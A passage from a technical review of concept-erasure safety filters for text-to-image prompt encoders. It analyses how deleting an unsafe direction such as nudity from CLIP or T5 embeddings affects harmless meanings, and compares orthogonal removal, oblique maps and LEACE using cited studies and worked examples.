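The gap between the clusters also seems to be small. Xiong and colleagues convert the overlap into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula

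score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(overlap − β) / 0.02))

where β is the threshold. With β at −0.06, an overlap of −0.10 gives a score of 0.12 and an overlap of −0.02 gives 0.88. The score therefore changes from mostly absent to mostly present within 0.08 of cosine. They tuned the value 0.02 by hand, so it indicates the scale on which they expected the clusters to differ and is not a measurement of the gap.

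### Why the formula needs the cleaned prompt

Xiong and colleagues also derive an exact expression for how strongly a concept is present. Let e′ be the embedding that the prompt would have without the concept, and suppose that adding the concept moves it along Δ, so that e = e′ + ρΔ. Taking the dot product of both sides with Δ and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (e · Δ − e′ · Δ) / |Δ|²

The term e′ · Δ is this prompt's baseline. Without it, the formula would include the baseline as part of the concept. But e′ is the cleaned embedding that the method is meant to find, so nobody can compute the term for a new prompt. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and use the threshold instead, which in effect replaces each prompt's baseline with a single cut-off for all prompts.

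Suppose, with invented numbers, that two prompts both have an overlap of −0.02. One describes a nude man in an office. Without "nude", its overlap would be −0.12, so the concept added 0.10. The other describes clothed people outside a sauna, with no nudity. A threshold of −0.06 would class both as nude.

The threshold works only if baselines vary less than the shift that the concept causes. If the baselines of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the concept adds a fixed amount d, and the threshold lies halfway between the two groups' averages, it misclassifies 2.3% of each group when d is 4σ and 16% when d is 2σ. The spread comes from differences in what the prompts are about. A component common to all prompts doesn't add to σ, because it shifts them equally.

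Researchers can measure these baselines offline, where they know both versions of a prompt. They can encode "a nude man in an office" and "a man in an office", record both overlaps, and repeat this for many scenes. The spread of the overlaps for the ordinary prompts is the σ of the calculation, and the average difference between the two sets of overlaps is d. Xiong and colleagues' program already keeps much of the context fixed between its groups, so a paired version of their test would need few changes.

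### Meanings that harmless subjects share with unsafe ones

Nudity involves people, skin and bodies, and it occurs in bathing, medicine and art. An encoder that represents these subjects well should place them closer to nudity than bicycles or soup are. Some overlap therefore correctly reflects meaning, and a better estimate of v wouldn't remove it.

A prompt for a classical nude statue differs from one for a bath because it does contain nudity. A correct nudity direction should therefore overlap strongly with it, and in the simple model that overlap belongs to s, not c. An operator may still allow the statue, but that depends on which nudity the operator considers acceptable, and a vector that points toward nudity does not contain that information.

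To test whether shared meaning causes the overlap, a researcher could keep the person, place and style fixed and change only the activity, as in "a woman bathing in a river" and "a woman fishing in a river". People could then rate how strongly each prompt suggests nudity. If prompts with higher ratings also overlap more with the unsafe direction, the cause is probably shared meaning rather than an accident of the encoder.

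Park and colleagues ran a related test on single words and short phrases. They built seven lists of 30 unsafe terms each, on topics from harassment to violence. For comparison, they used 180 general harmless terms, such as "mountain", "pizza" and "teacher", and 150 safety-adjacent ones. They trained a linear classifier to separate the pooled embeddings of unsafe and general terms.

The classifier flagged 94.5% of unsafe terms that were not in its training data. It also wrongly flagged 3.4% of general terms and 27.0% of safety-adjacent ones. A safety-adjacent term was therefore about eight times as likely as a general one to fall on the unsafe side.

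This result is good evidence that some allowed meanings lie close to unsafe ones in CLIP's space. But the classifier learned only to separate unsafe terms from everyday ones. A boundary between "stabbing" and "pizza" may partly separate serious subjects from pleasant ones, and "surgery" would then fall on the unsafe side even if the encoder distinguishes it from stabbing. Training on safety-adjacent terms labelled as harmless would show how much of the 27.0% another linear boundary could avoid.

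Some terms appear in more than one list, which affects the figure in both directions. "Bleeding" is among both the unsafe self-harm terms and the allowed medical ones, and "skinning" is in both the shocking list and the butchery list. A word on its own has one embedding, so no classifier can label it correctly in both places. Seven other terms, including "doctor", "athlete" and "cooking", are in both the general and the safety-adjacent lists, which probably makes the safety-adjacent group look easier to classify than it is.

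The safety-adjacent lists cover combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and butchery and wildlife, so they concern violence and injury much more than nudity. They omit swimwear, breastfeeding and life drawing, and the medical list covers emergencies rather than anatomy. "Beach" and "swimming" are in the general list. The 27.0% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a nudity filter would flag such subjects. Testing 30 terms for each subject with a classifier trained only on sexual terms would provide that estimate.

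### Associations learned from the web

A word can also overlap with nudity because of the images it is paired with in the training data. If captions with "woman" accompany sexual images more often than captions with "man" do, CLIP's training can move the embedding of "woman" toward sexual content, even though neither word implies nudity more than the other. This part of the overlap reflects what people post online rather than what the user requested.

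An early audit of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, gave reason to expect such associations. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found pornographic and misogynistic material in the collection and reported that searches for words only loosely connected with women returned pornographic images. The search tool ranked images by CLIP similarity, so these results reflect both the collection and CLIP.

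OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a different collection, which it didn't release, so the audit can't show how often words for women and sexual images appeared together there. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification Bias*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2023) later directly tested nine models trained with CLIP's objective. They found that, in professions such as medicine and science, images of women were more strongly associated with sexual descriptions than images of men were.

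That experiment compared images with text, whereas a prompt filter compares text with a direction made from text. The experiment makes a gendered overlap likely but doesn't measure its size in a filter. A direct test would measure the difference in overlap between paired prompts, such as "a woman on a beach" and "a man on a beach", over many settings. Neither prompt mentions nudity, and the common component cancels in the difference, so a consistent gap would point to association.

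The way v is estimated could alone produce the same gap, if most of the unsafe examples describe women and their safe counterparts don't. A test would compute one direction from pairs about men and another from pairs about women, then measure the gap along each. If "woman" overlaps more with both directions, the encoder's associations are the more likely cause.

Association and shared meaning can be hard to separate. For example, massage involves bare skin, and the word also appears in sexual advertising. The distinction affects what counts as a mistake by a filter. Changing a massage scene may be a side effect of removing a related meaning, while treating prompts about women as more sexual than prompts about men repeats a bias in the data.

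### Errors from a short word list

The remaining cause lies in the estimate. Suppose that each matched pair gives the difference δ + ηᵢ, where δ is the true shift and ηᵢ is an error particular to the pair. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the mean of n pairs has an expected squared length of

|δ|² + σ² / n

where σ² here is the average squared length of one error. If the errors are typically twice as long as the shift, so that σ² = 4|δ|², a direction from ten pairs has a cosine of about 0.85 with the true one. With 100 pairs the cosine is about 0.98, and with one pair it is only 0.45.

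These errors raise the overlap for some harmless prompts and lower it for others. They most affect prompts that resemble the accidental features of the list. Park and colleagues' self-harm list, for example, includes "hanging", "cutting" and "burning". A direction computed from such words would probably overlap with "a painting hanging on a wall" and "a chef cutting vegetables".

Park and colleagues tested how much a result depends on the list of terms. They drew two subsets of terms from the same category, computed a subspace from each, and measured the overlap between the subspaces, where 1 means identical. Random subspaces of rank k would score about k/768 on average.

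| Terms in each subset | Unsafe categories | Harmless categories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.342 | 0.372 |
| 10 | 0.563 | 0.618 |
| 20 | 0.646 | 0.728 |

Two five-word lists for the same category produced subspaces that agreed by only about a third. Subspaces for harmless categories were about as unstable, so the problem comes from short lists in general.

The last row may make the subspaces look more stable than they are, because the subsets may have shared terms. Park and colleagues describe the subsets as disjoint, but each category has only 30 terms, and two disjoint subsets of 20 would need 40. The test also concerns whole subspaces, and a single averaged direction is usually more stable than the weaker directions in a subspace.

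The same resampling can show how much of a prompt's overlap comes from the list. A researcher would estimate v separately from each half of a long list and compare the prompt's overlap with the two estimates. Any difference between the overlaps is estimation error. Agreement doesn't rule out a bias shared by both halves. If one language model wrote the whole list and used women in most of its sexual examples, both estimates would include a component for women, so comparing lists from different sources is a better check.

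### Separation inside the encoder

Unsafe and harmless meanings may be easier to tell apart at an earlier stage of the encoder than in its final pooled embedding. *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks for unsafe directions in the encoder's attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which run self-attention in parallel, each with its own learned weights. The layer then combines their outputs and adds the result to the vectors from the layer below.

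This mixing can create overlap. Suppose one head contributes 1 along some direction when a prompt mentions nudity, and another contributes 0.5 along the same direction when a prompt mentions a person. The two signals are distinct in the heads' separate outputs. After the layer adds them, a prompt about a clothed person has an overlap of 0.5 with the direction, and the head that produced it can no longer be identified from the sum.

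Wang and colleagues collected more than 35,000 harmless, unsafe and adversarial prompts. The adversarial prompts were generated by algorithms to evade safeguards. They plotted the pooled embeddings in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The harmless and unsafe prompts overlapped considerably. For example, adding "naked" to "A woman stands on the beach, facing the sea" can leave the pooled embedding close to that of the original sentence.

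Some of the corresponding plots for individual heads showed the same overlap, while others showed a clear boundary between harmless and unsafe prompts. One head separated violent and hateful prompts from harmless ones but did not separate sexual prompts from them, and another separated sexual and hateful prompts but not violent ones.

These plots suggest that the pooled embedding is worse, but they don't prove it. Principal component analysis ignores the labels, so two classes can overlap in the plot and still be well separated along one of the other 766 dimensions. Park and colleagues' classifier used only the pooled embedding and still separated most unsafe terms from general ones. Their short terms are easier to classify than full prompts, but the result shows that the pooled embedding keeps a good deal of usable information.

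Comparing layers gives stronger evidence because the detector stays the same. Wang and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to compute a direction from each attention head's output at the end token, then projected prompts onto these directions and averaged the results. When they used the heads of one layer at a time, detection in the two CLIP encoders tended to be more accurate with the middle layers than with the early or final ones. In T5, the later layers worked better. Mixing in the late layers may therefore blur unsafe meanings in CLIP but not in every encoder.

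With all heads together, the detector for Stable Diffusion v1.4's encoder caught 98.3% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 0.85% of harmless ones. That false-alarm rate is much lower than the one Park and colleagues found for safety-adjacent terms, but the harmless prompts here were captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The researchers had also removed every caption that contained a sensitive word, so the test excluded many of the prompts most likely to overlap with unsafe ones.

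The two classes also differed in style: COCO captions are plain descriptions, while the unsafe prompts from I2P came from users of an image-generation site. A detector could partly learn to recognise how those users write, and two results are consistent with this. With only ten training prompts, the detector caught 91.7% of unsafe prompts with 2.8% false alarms. It also flagged 96.5% of the milder I2P prompts, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.4% of them. But the moderation tool may just work poorly on image prompts, so telling the explanations apart would require testing harmless prompts from the same site.

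Better separation inside the encoder doesn't directly solve the problem for a filter that edits the encoder's output, because the heads' contributions are already combined there. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting the unsafe directions from the heads' contributions at every token before recombining them. The number of unsafe images fell as they increased the strength of the subtraction, but the edited embeddings moved outside their normal range and image quality often suffered. They recommend the procedure for studying the encoder but advise against using it directly to erase concepts.

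## What deleting a direction does to nearby meanings

Overlap causes harm only when a filter acts on it. Orthogonal removal deletes the part of a harmless prompt's meaning that lies along v, and the size of the loss depends only on the overlap c.

### How much of a harmless prompt remains

Let h be a harmless embedding of length 1. Orthogonal removal turns it into

h′ = h − cv

The squared length of h′ is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c². The dot product of h and h′ is also 1 − c², and dividing it by the length of h′ gives √(1 − c²), the cosine between the embedding before and after removal.

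| Overlap c | Squared length lost | Cosine between before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.44 |

Doubling the overlap from 0.3 to 0.6 quadruples the loss, and a negative overlap causes the same loss as a positive one of the same size. Scaling h′ back to length 1 doesn't restore the original direction.

How a researcher estimates v affects which row applies. If v is the embedding of a bare phrase, the common component alone could produce an overlap of 0.6, as in the earlier illustration. Xiong and colleagues, who subtract the empty prompt, set their thresholds between −0.06 and −0.30. With overlaps of that size, deleting v removes between 0.4% and 9% of an embedding's squared length, though even a small change in an embedding may visibly change the picture.

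Removal also changes how harmless meanings relate to one another. If two harmless embeddings g and h have overlaps c_g and c_h with v, their cosine after removal is

(g · h − c_g c_h) / √((1 − c_g²)(1 − c_h²))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bathing" and "massage" each have an overlap of 0.6 with the nudity direction and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. "Soup" has no overlap with nudity and a cosine of 0.2 with "bathing". Removing the nudity direction lowers the cosine between "bathing" and "massage" to 0.22 and raises the cosine between "bathing" and "soup" to 0.25. "Bathing" is now closer to "soup" than to "massage", although neither "bathing" nor "massage" was an unsafe prompt.

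In the extreme case, two embeddings differ only along v, so they can be written as r + αv and r + βv, where r is at right angles to v. Deleting v turns both into r, which makes them the same for every later step. For example, if v comes from matched pairs of nude and clothed people, the embeddings of "a nude man" and "a clothed man" may differ in little besides v. Deleting v then removes "clothed" as well as "nude", so the generator has to fill in the clothing from the rest of the prompt.

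Measurements on real encoders fit the general pattern. When Park and colleagues removed an unsafe subspace from pooled embeddings in CLIP, OpenCLIP and T5, unsafe terms moved more than safety-adjacent or general terms in all three encoders.

### Why the baseline goes with the unsafe part

In the simple model, a prompt with unsafe content has the embedding e = h + sv. A perfect filter would return h, the embedding of the same prompt without the unsafe addition. Orthogonal removal instead gives

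h + sv − (c + s)v = h − cv

The filter subtracts both sv, the unsafe addition, and cv, which a clean version of the prompt would also have had. Subtracting cv causes damage of length |c| whatever the value of s, so for the same c, the filter does as much damage to a prompt with no unsafe content as to one full of it. In the earlier example, where c is 1/3 and s is 1/2, two fifths of what the filter subtracts belongs to the harmless concept.

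Weaker removal does less damage, but it removes proportionally less of the unsafe addition. If the filter subtracts a fraction λ of the component along v, it leaves (1 − λ)s of the unsafe addition and does damage of λ|c|. Lowering λ from 1 to 1/2 halves the damage and leaves half of the nudity. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image models that had unlearned a concept, which is a different kind of edit from changing a prompt's embedding. The damage depended on both the strength of the erasure and how entangled the concepts were. For example, erasing "horse" also spoiled pictures of donkeys and zebras.

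One improvement is to stop treating zero as the neutral value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, make this argument about the internal vectors of language models. Those vectors often lie far from the origin, and the usual level of a concept is rarely "none". *COSMIC* (2025) likewise points out that full deletion removes the lower level of a concept that harmless prompts can have. Marshall and colleagues choose a reference vector e₀ and restore its component along v:

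e − (e · v)v + (e₀ · v)v

If e₀ is the mean embedding of many harmless prompts, then e₀ · v is their average baseline, c̄. The result is h + (c̄ − c)v, so the error falls from |c| to |c − c̄|. This works well when most of the baseline comes from the common component, because all prompts then have nearly the same c.

Setting every prompt's component to c̄ works less well when baselines differ by topic. Suppose c̄ is 0.30. A bathing prompt with a baseline of 0.35 ends up only 0.05 from that baseline, compared with 0.35 under orthogonal removal. But a soup prompt with a baseline of 0.05 moves 0.25 toward nudity, whereas orthogonal removal would move it only 0.05 in the opposite direction.

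### Deleting v while keeping a chosen direction

Orthogonal removal is only one of many linear maps that delete v. An oblique map also sends v to zero, but it can leave a chosen harmless direction h exactly as it was. The following map does both:

Px = x − (a · x)v, where a = (v − ch) / (1 − c²)

The map subtracts v in proportion to an embedding's dot product with a. The dot product of a with v is 1, so the map removes v completely. Its dot product with h is 0, so h stays unchanged. Anything at right angles to both v and h also stays unchanged. The map therefore sends e = h + sv to h, as a perfect filter would.

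The map also stretches some other vectors. We can write h as cv + √(1 − c²)t, where t is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Because the map sends v to zero and keeps h, it must send √(1 − c²)t to h. This stretches t from length 1 to length 1/√(1 − c²). The argument uses only the two requirements, so it applies to every linear map that meets them. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove this lower bound on the maximum stretch and show that a map can attain it. Their example turns every embedding into a multiple of h, so it would be useless as a filter. The map P above has the same maximum stretch and keeps the rest of the space.

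Samanta and colleagues also give an inequality for approximate solutions. If a map deletes v completely and never lengthens a vector, it must move h by at least 1 − √(1 − c²).

| Overlap c | Least stretch if h stays exact | Least change to h with no stretching | Change to h under orthogonal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

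At an overlap of 0.3, protecting h requires very little stretching. The required stretch grows without limit as the overlap approaches 1. At 1 or −1, deleting v while protecting h is impossible because v and h lie on the same line.

The stretch can affect prompts that had no overlap with v. If v = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8), then t = (0, 1), and the oblique map sends t to (0.75, 1), which points partly toward v. If h stood for life drawing, t might resemble drawing without the nudity, and a prompt for a still life would move toward nudity. The stretch can also amplify an error in v. If the true unsafe shift has an extra component of 0.1 along t, orthogonal removal leaves it at 0.1, while the oblique map at c = 0.9 turns it into 0.23 along h.

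Protecting a concept's score is a weaker requirement than protecting its vector. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, erase concepts from image embeddings in CLIP's space to find out which ones a classifier relies on. Their formula sets an embedding's dot products with the erased concepts to zero and holds its dot products with other listed concepts fixed:

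e − CG⁺(Cᵀe − τ), where G = CᵀC

The columns of C are the concept vectors, τ lists the desired dot products, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, a substitute that exists even when G has no inverse. With one erased concept v and one protected concept h, the formula turns h itself into (h − cv)/(1 − c²). This vector has the right dot product with h, but it is only a longer version of the one orthogonal removal produces. The formula does not constrain concepts that are not in C, and Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasure may unintentionally change other concepts.

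Protecting concepts too close to the target can also weaken the erasure. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), which removes people and other concepts from image models, found that erasure was weaker when protecting a set of closely related concepts than when protecting random ones, because the protected subspace included part of the target.

### What LEACE guarantees

An operator can't list every harmless meaning that needs protection. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) instead computes the oblique map from embeddings with labels, such as unsafe and harmless. The method, least-squares concept erasure, prevents any linear classifier from detecting the label. Among the linear maps plus a constant that achieve this, it uses the one that changes the embeddings least.

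Here, a label is "impossible to detect" if no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean embedding. A linear classifier's average error on a class is at least its error on the class mean, so if the means coincide, the classifier can do no better than always guessing its output for the shared mean. For two classes, the map must therefore delete δ = μ_u − μ_s, the difference of class means.

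"Least change" refers to the average squared distance between each embedding and its edited version. The same map minimises this average for every way of measuring length that comes from an inner product. With two classes, their formula reduces to

r(e) = e − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(e − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where μ is the mean of all the embeddings and Σ is their covariance. The fraction in brackets measures how far an embedding leans toward the unsafe class, using the same weighting as linear discriminant analysis. The method thus detects with one vector and subtracts along another, which avoids the problem of deleting a classifier's normal.

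The earlier invented example shows what the guarantee does not cover. The coordinates stand for nudity, the presence of a person, and the common component. Half the prompts describe nude people, a quarter describe clothed people, and a quarter describe landscapes, so δ is (1, 1, 0). The last column of the table shows a variant with the same linear map but a different constant, chosen to keep the harmless mean in place.

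| Prompt | Before | After LEACE | Harmless mean kept in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude person | (1, 2, 5) | (0.5, 1.5, 5) | (0, 1, 5) |
| Clothed person | (0, 2, 5) | (0.5, 2.5, 5) | (0, 2, 5) |
| Landscape | (0, 0, 5) | (0.5, 0.5, 5) | (0, 0, 5) |

After LEACE, the unsafe and harmless means are both (0.5, 1.5, 5), so a linear classifier can't detect the label, as LEACE guarantees. But LEACE also adds half a unit of nudity to both the clothed person and the landscape, because it moves both class means to their joint mean. This is a poor result for a filter that runs on every prompt, since it changes harmless ones. The variant leaves both harmless prompts unchanged, and a linear classifier still can't detect the label. Its average squared change is 1, against 0.5 for LEACE, so minimizing the average change across all prompts doesn't minimize the change to harmless ones.

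Under both maps, the nude person's embedding loses part of its "person" coordinate, because the difference between the class means has a "person" component and making the means equal requires removing the whole difference. LEACE gives no guarantee about a concept that is correlated with the label in this way. The average squared change can also be small even when a rare subject changes a lot. If one prompt in a thousand is about life drawing and its embedding moves by a full unit, it adds only 0.001 to the average.

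A nonlinear classifier can still find the nude person in the table by checking whether the second coordinate is between 1 and 2. Saillenfest and Lemberger point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) that nonlinear predictors can often recover a concept after linear erasure. Image generators are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use a concept that a linear classifier can't detect.

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the embeddings that BERT, a language model, produced for short biographies. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, even though professions correlate with gender. These figures are averages over all professions, so the loss could be larger in those dominated by one gender.

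The choice among projections that delete the same direction matters more when the model that uses the edited embeddings is not retrained. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that a linear classifier retrained on the edited embeddings makes the same predictions whichever of these projections is used, provided that it is trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The projections keep the same linear information but arrange it differently. An image generator trained on unedited embeddings is not retrained, so the arrangement affects its output.

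Belrose and colleagues measured this effect in language models, which they also left fixed. They erased information about parts of speech from the input to every layer, using either LEACE or an older method that ignores correlations between coordinates and doesn't restore the mean. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte of text, both with no edit and after they removed a random subspace of equal size. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with the older method, and LEACE did less damage in all seven models. Some of the increase is unavoidable because predicting text requires grammar, but the gap between the methods is due to the choice of map.

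SPLICE, a method by Holstege and colleagues, deletes the unwanted label and also guarantees that the embeddings keep their covariance with one chosen harmless label, such as a person's profession. It needs data with both labels, and it has no solution if the two labels depend on the same direction after the data are transformed to have equal variance in every direction.

### Two opposite features in a toy network

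Samanta and colleagues tested what happens when a harmless feature and an unwanted one lie on the same line. They trained small autoencoders to compress 16 features, each present with a probability of 0.1, into four numbers and then reconstruct them. The researchers set the directions of the harmless feature, A, and the unwanted one, B, exactly opposite (cosine −1). They then tried to remove B and measured the squared error in the reconstruction of A, averaged over 30 networks.

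| Edit | ROC-AUC for detecting B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Retrain the output layer to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both edits to the compressed representation reduced the detection of B to chance and more than doubled the error on A. The edited networks did slightly worse on A than a network that always reported it as absent, which would have an error of about 0.041. This agrees with the formula, because 1 − c² is zero when c is −1. LEACE still met its guarantee, which does not include preserving A.

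Retraining the output layer removed B from the output without affecting A, because each feature has its own output weights. But this only hid B, since restoring one number, the bias of B's output, raised detection of B from 0.505 to 0.815 in a larger set of 100 such networks.

The experiment used synthetic features in the worst possible arrangement, so it illustrates the geometry but doesn't estimate the damage in a text encoder. But opposite features can also arise in networks that learn their own directions. In another 1,200 such networks, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs when they occurred independently, and in 48% when the training data never showed both together. Keeping the features apart also made each one a little rarer, which may account for part of the rise. Nudity and full clothing rarely describe the same person, so their directions may be more likely to end up nearly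 opposite than those of nudity and bathing.

### When erasing a label does little harm

Erasure can also improve embeddings. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase information about either language or source from document embeddings, because texts from the same source tend to look similar whatever they are about. In one test, they searched for matching summaries of Swiss court cases across German and Italian. The embedding model E5-large ranked the correct match first 17.5% of the time before language was erased and 82.6% of the time afterward.

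They also checked for side effects on unrelated material. They fitted erasers to two pairs of sources (congressional bills and newspapers, and two collections of legal summaries), then applied them to standard tests of searching legal and news texts and of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Average performance did not fall with either of the two embedding models they tried.

What else a deletion removes depends on how the label relates to the content. Fan and colleagues model an embedding as a sum of content, source and other parts that are uncorrelated with one another. The Swiss summaries nearly fit this model, because many of the same cases appear in both languages. The mean German and Italian embeddings therefore differ in language but hardly in subject, so deleting the difference between them removes little besides language.

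Content that overlaps with the deleted direction can survive if it is uncorrelated with the label. Suppose again that nudity shifts embeddings by (1, 0), while a harmless property varies widely along (1, 1) in both classes. The property overlaps with nudity by 0.71, and orthogonal removal would change (1, 1) to (0, 1). LEACE instead measures nudity with a vector close to (1, −1). This measurement is nearly zero for the harmless property, so LEACE leaves the property almost unchanged.

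Using labels to choose what to remove also worked better in practice. When Fan and colleagues removed leading principal components, which are computed without labels, instead of using LEACE, the improvements were less consistent and performance on the unrelated tests dropped sharply. In these collections, the directions in which embeddings vary most encode language or source, but they can also encode meaning that other tasks need.

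The tests are less sensitive than image generation to a change that affects all texts alike. They compare edited embeddings with each other, so such a change mostly cancels out. An image generator processes edited embeddings with weights it learned from unedited ones, so the same change could shift every picture.

An unsafe label is also harder to separate from content than a language is. A court ruling can mean the same thing in German and Italian, but collections of sexual prompts contain more people, bodies and bedrooms than collections of ordinary prompts. Fitting LEACE to matched pairs of prompts would balance the people and places, but it couldn't balance subjects such as life drawing, where removing the nudity changes what the prompt is about.

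## Whether unsafe content is one direction or many

Deleting one direction protects an image generator only if unsafe prompts share that direction. Nudity, hate and violence may have little in common, so some safeguards delete an unsafe subspace spanned by several directions. The subspace's rank is the number of independent directions in it. A useful subspace captures most unsafe meaning, including kinds its builders didn't list (coverage), and deleting it disturbs little harmless meaning (selectivity).

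Some researchers expect a small subspace to capture unsafe content without removing much else. Li and colleagues intend their learned vector to move any prompt toward a "safe region", reducing pornography and violence at the same time. Park and colleagues argue instead that people apply the label "unsafe" to unrelated meanings. If so, a small subspace would miss many of these meanings, and enlarging it to include them would also remove a lot of other content.

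The number of directions may depend on how broad the concept is. A small subspace could cover nudity even if none covers nudity, fraud and self-harm together.

### Evidence that a single concept is compact

The strongest evidence for the compact view comes from narrow concepts. Chen and colleagues removed ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion v1.4 one at a time, then prompted the model with other names for the removed object, such as "jet" and "aircraft". An image classifier recognised the object in 8.0% of the resulting images on average, compared with 83.6% before removal, so directions found for one name also covered its synonyms. Removal also affected the other nine kinds of object, whose recognition fell from 98.6% to 91.1%.

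One direction was too few even for some narrow concepts. Van Gogh painted in several styles, so Chen and colleagues add a direction for each additional reference painting. Their algorithm accepts a painting only if it is similar enough to the first, which excludes the paintings that differ most.

It also deletes the directions one after another, which can give a different result from deleting their span. For example, suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding is (0, 1). Deleting the span would leave (0, 0), but deleting the second direction and then the first leaves (0, 0.36), which still overlaps with the second.

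Yoon and colleagues measured how far prompts' token embeddings lay from a nudity subspace. Captions of everyday photographs lay farther away than prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts. Prompts closer to the subspace tended to produce images with higher nudity scores. One subspace can therefore hold reusable information about nudity, but the test did not include prompts about swimwear or life drawing.

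### Comparing the subspaces of seven categories

Park and colleagues tested whether different kinds of unsafe content share a subspace. Their categories are harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence, with 30 terms each. They computed a subspace for each category and compared the subspaces by their principal angles.

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on, until there are as many angles as the rank. For example, a floor and a wall meet along a line, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°.

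If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of UᵀV. The subspace overlap is the average of the squared cosines:

overlap(U, V) = (1/k) Σ cos²θⱼ

where k is the rank. The floor and the wall have an overlap of 0.5.

The chance value follows from this formula. UᵀV contains k² cosines, whose squares average 1/768 for random vectors. The squares therefore add up to about k²/768, and dividing by k gives k/768. Park and colleagues averaged their results over ranks from 4 to 12, for which the chance value averages about 0.010.

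They also measured two kinds of harmless category for comparison, unrelated subjects and groups of dog breed names.

| Categories compared | Subspace overlap | Multiple of chance | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.028 | 2.7 | 80° |
| Unrelated harmless | 0.021 | 2.0 | 82° |
| Groups of dog breeds | 0.076 | 7.3 | 74° |

The unsafe categories overlapped only slightly more than unrelated harmless ones, and much less than the dog groups. Unstable word lists can't explain this low overlap, because lists from the same category had an average overlap of 0.342 even with only five terms each.

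### A shared direction that the comparison would miss

For this comparison, Park and colleagues centred each category's embeddings. If all unsafe terms differ from harmless ones along one direction, that shift is part of every category's mean, and centring removes it.

Suppose each term has three coordinates, and the first is 1 for every unsafe term and 0 for every harmless one. Hate terms are (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and violence terms are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). After centring, hate terms vary only along the second coordinate and violence terms only along the third, so their subspace overlap is zero. But the first coordinate still separates every unsafe term from every harmless one.

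The dog groups show the same limitation. Every breed is a dog, but the groups' overlap is only 0.076, because centring removes most of what all dogs have in common. The low overlap between unsafe categories is good evidence that their terms vary in different ways, but it doesn't rule out a shared shift from harmless to unsafe.

Park and colleagues' linear classifier succeeded on new unsafe terms, which suggests such a shift, but its training terms covered all seven categories. Training a classifier on six categories and testing it on the seventh would show whether the shift carries over to a new kind of harm.

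### Holding out a category

Park and colleagues did test transfer to a new category, but with subspaces instead of a classifier. They built a subspace from six categories and computed

transfer ratio = coverage of the seventh category / coverage of the other six

Coverage is the average share of a vector's squared length that lies in the subspace. If the subspace covered the new category as well as the old ones, the ratio of new to old coverage would be near 1. Coverage of the new category stayed far below that of the others. The size of the gap varied between categories, and raising the rank didn't close it.

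Part of this gap is unavoidable because the denominator measures coverage on the same 180 terms that produced the subspace. At rank 180, the subspace would contain all of them, whatever they meant. New terms from the same six categories would probably also score lower, given how much the subspaces change when the terms change. Dividing by their coverage instead would show how much of the gap comes from the change of category.

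The common component has the opposite effect on the ratio. If the embeddings aren't centred, the subspace also captures this component, which raises both coverages and moves the ratio toward 1. Park and colleagues don't say whether they centred the embeddings for this test.

### How many directions the terms occupy

A subspace with too little coverage can be made larger, at a cost in selectivity. To estimate how large it would have to be, Park and colleagues computed the effective rank of the unsafe terms. This number is high when the embeddings vary about equally along many directions and low when a few directions dominate. If σⱼ are the singular values of the matrix of embeddings, then

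pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σσ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 70% of the total and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

Park and colleagues report about 22 for a single category and 187.47 for all seven categories together. They conclude that covering the terms from all seven requires removing many directions.

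These values partly reflect the length of the lists. Effective rank can't exceed the number of terms, so the limits are 30 and 210, or 29 and 209 if the embeddings are centred. A list of 30 harmless words such as "mountain" and "guitar" might also score about 22, so without that comparison the figures don't show that unsafe meaning is unusually spread out. Thirty random directions would score about 28, and the lower score for 30 unsafe terms suggests that terms in the same category share some structure.

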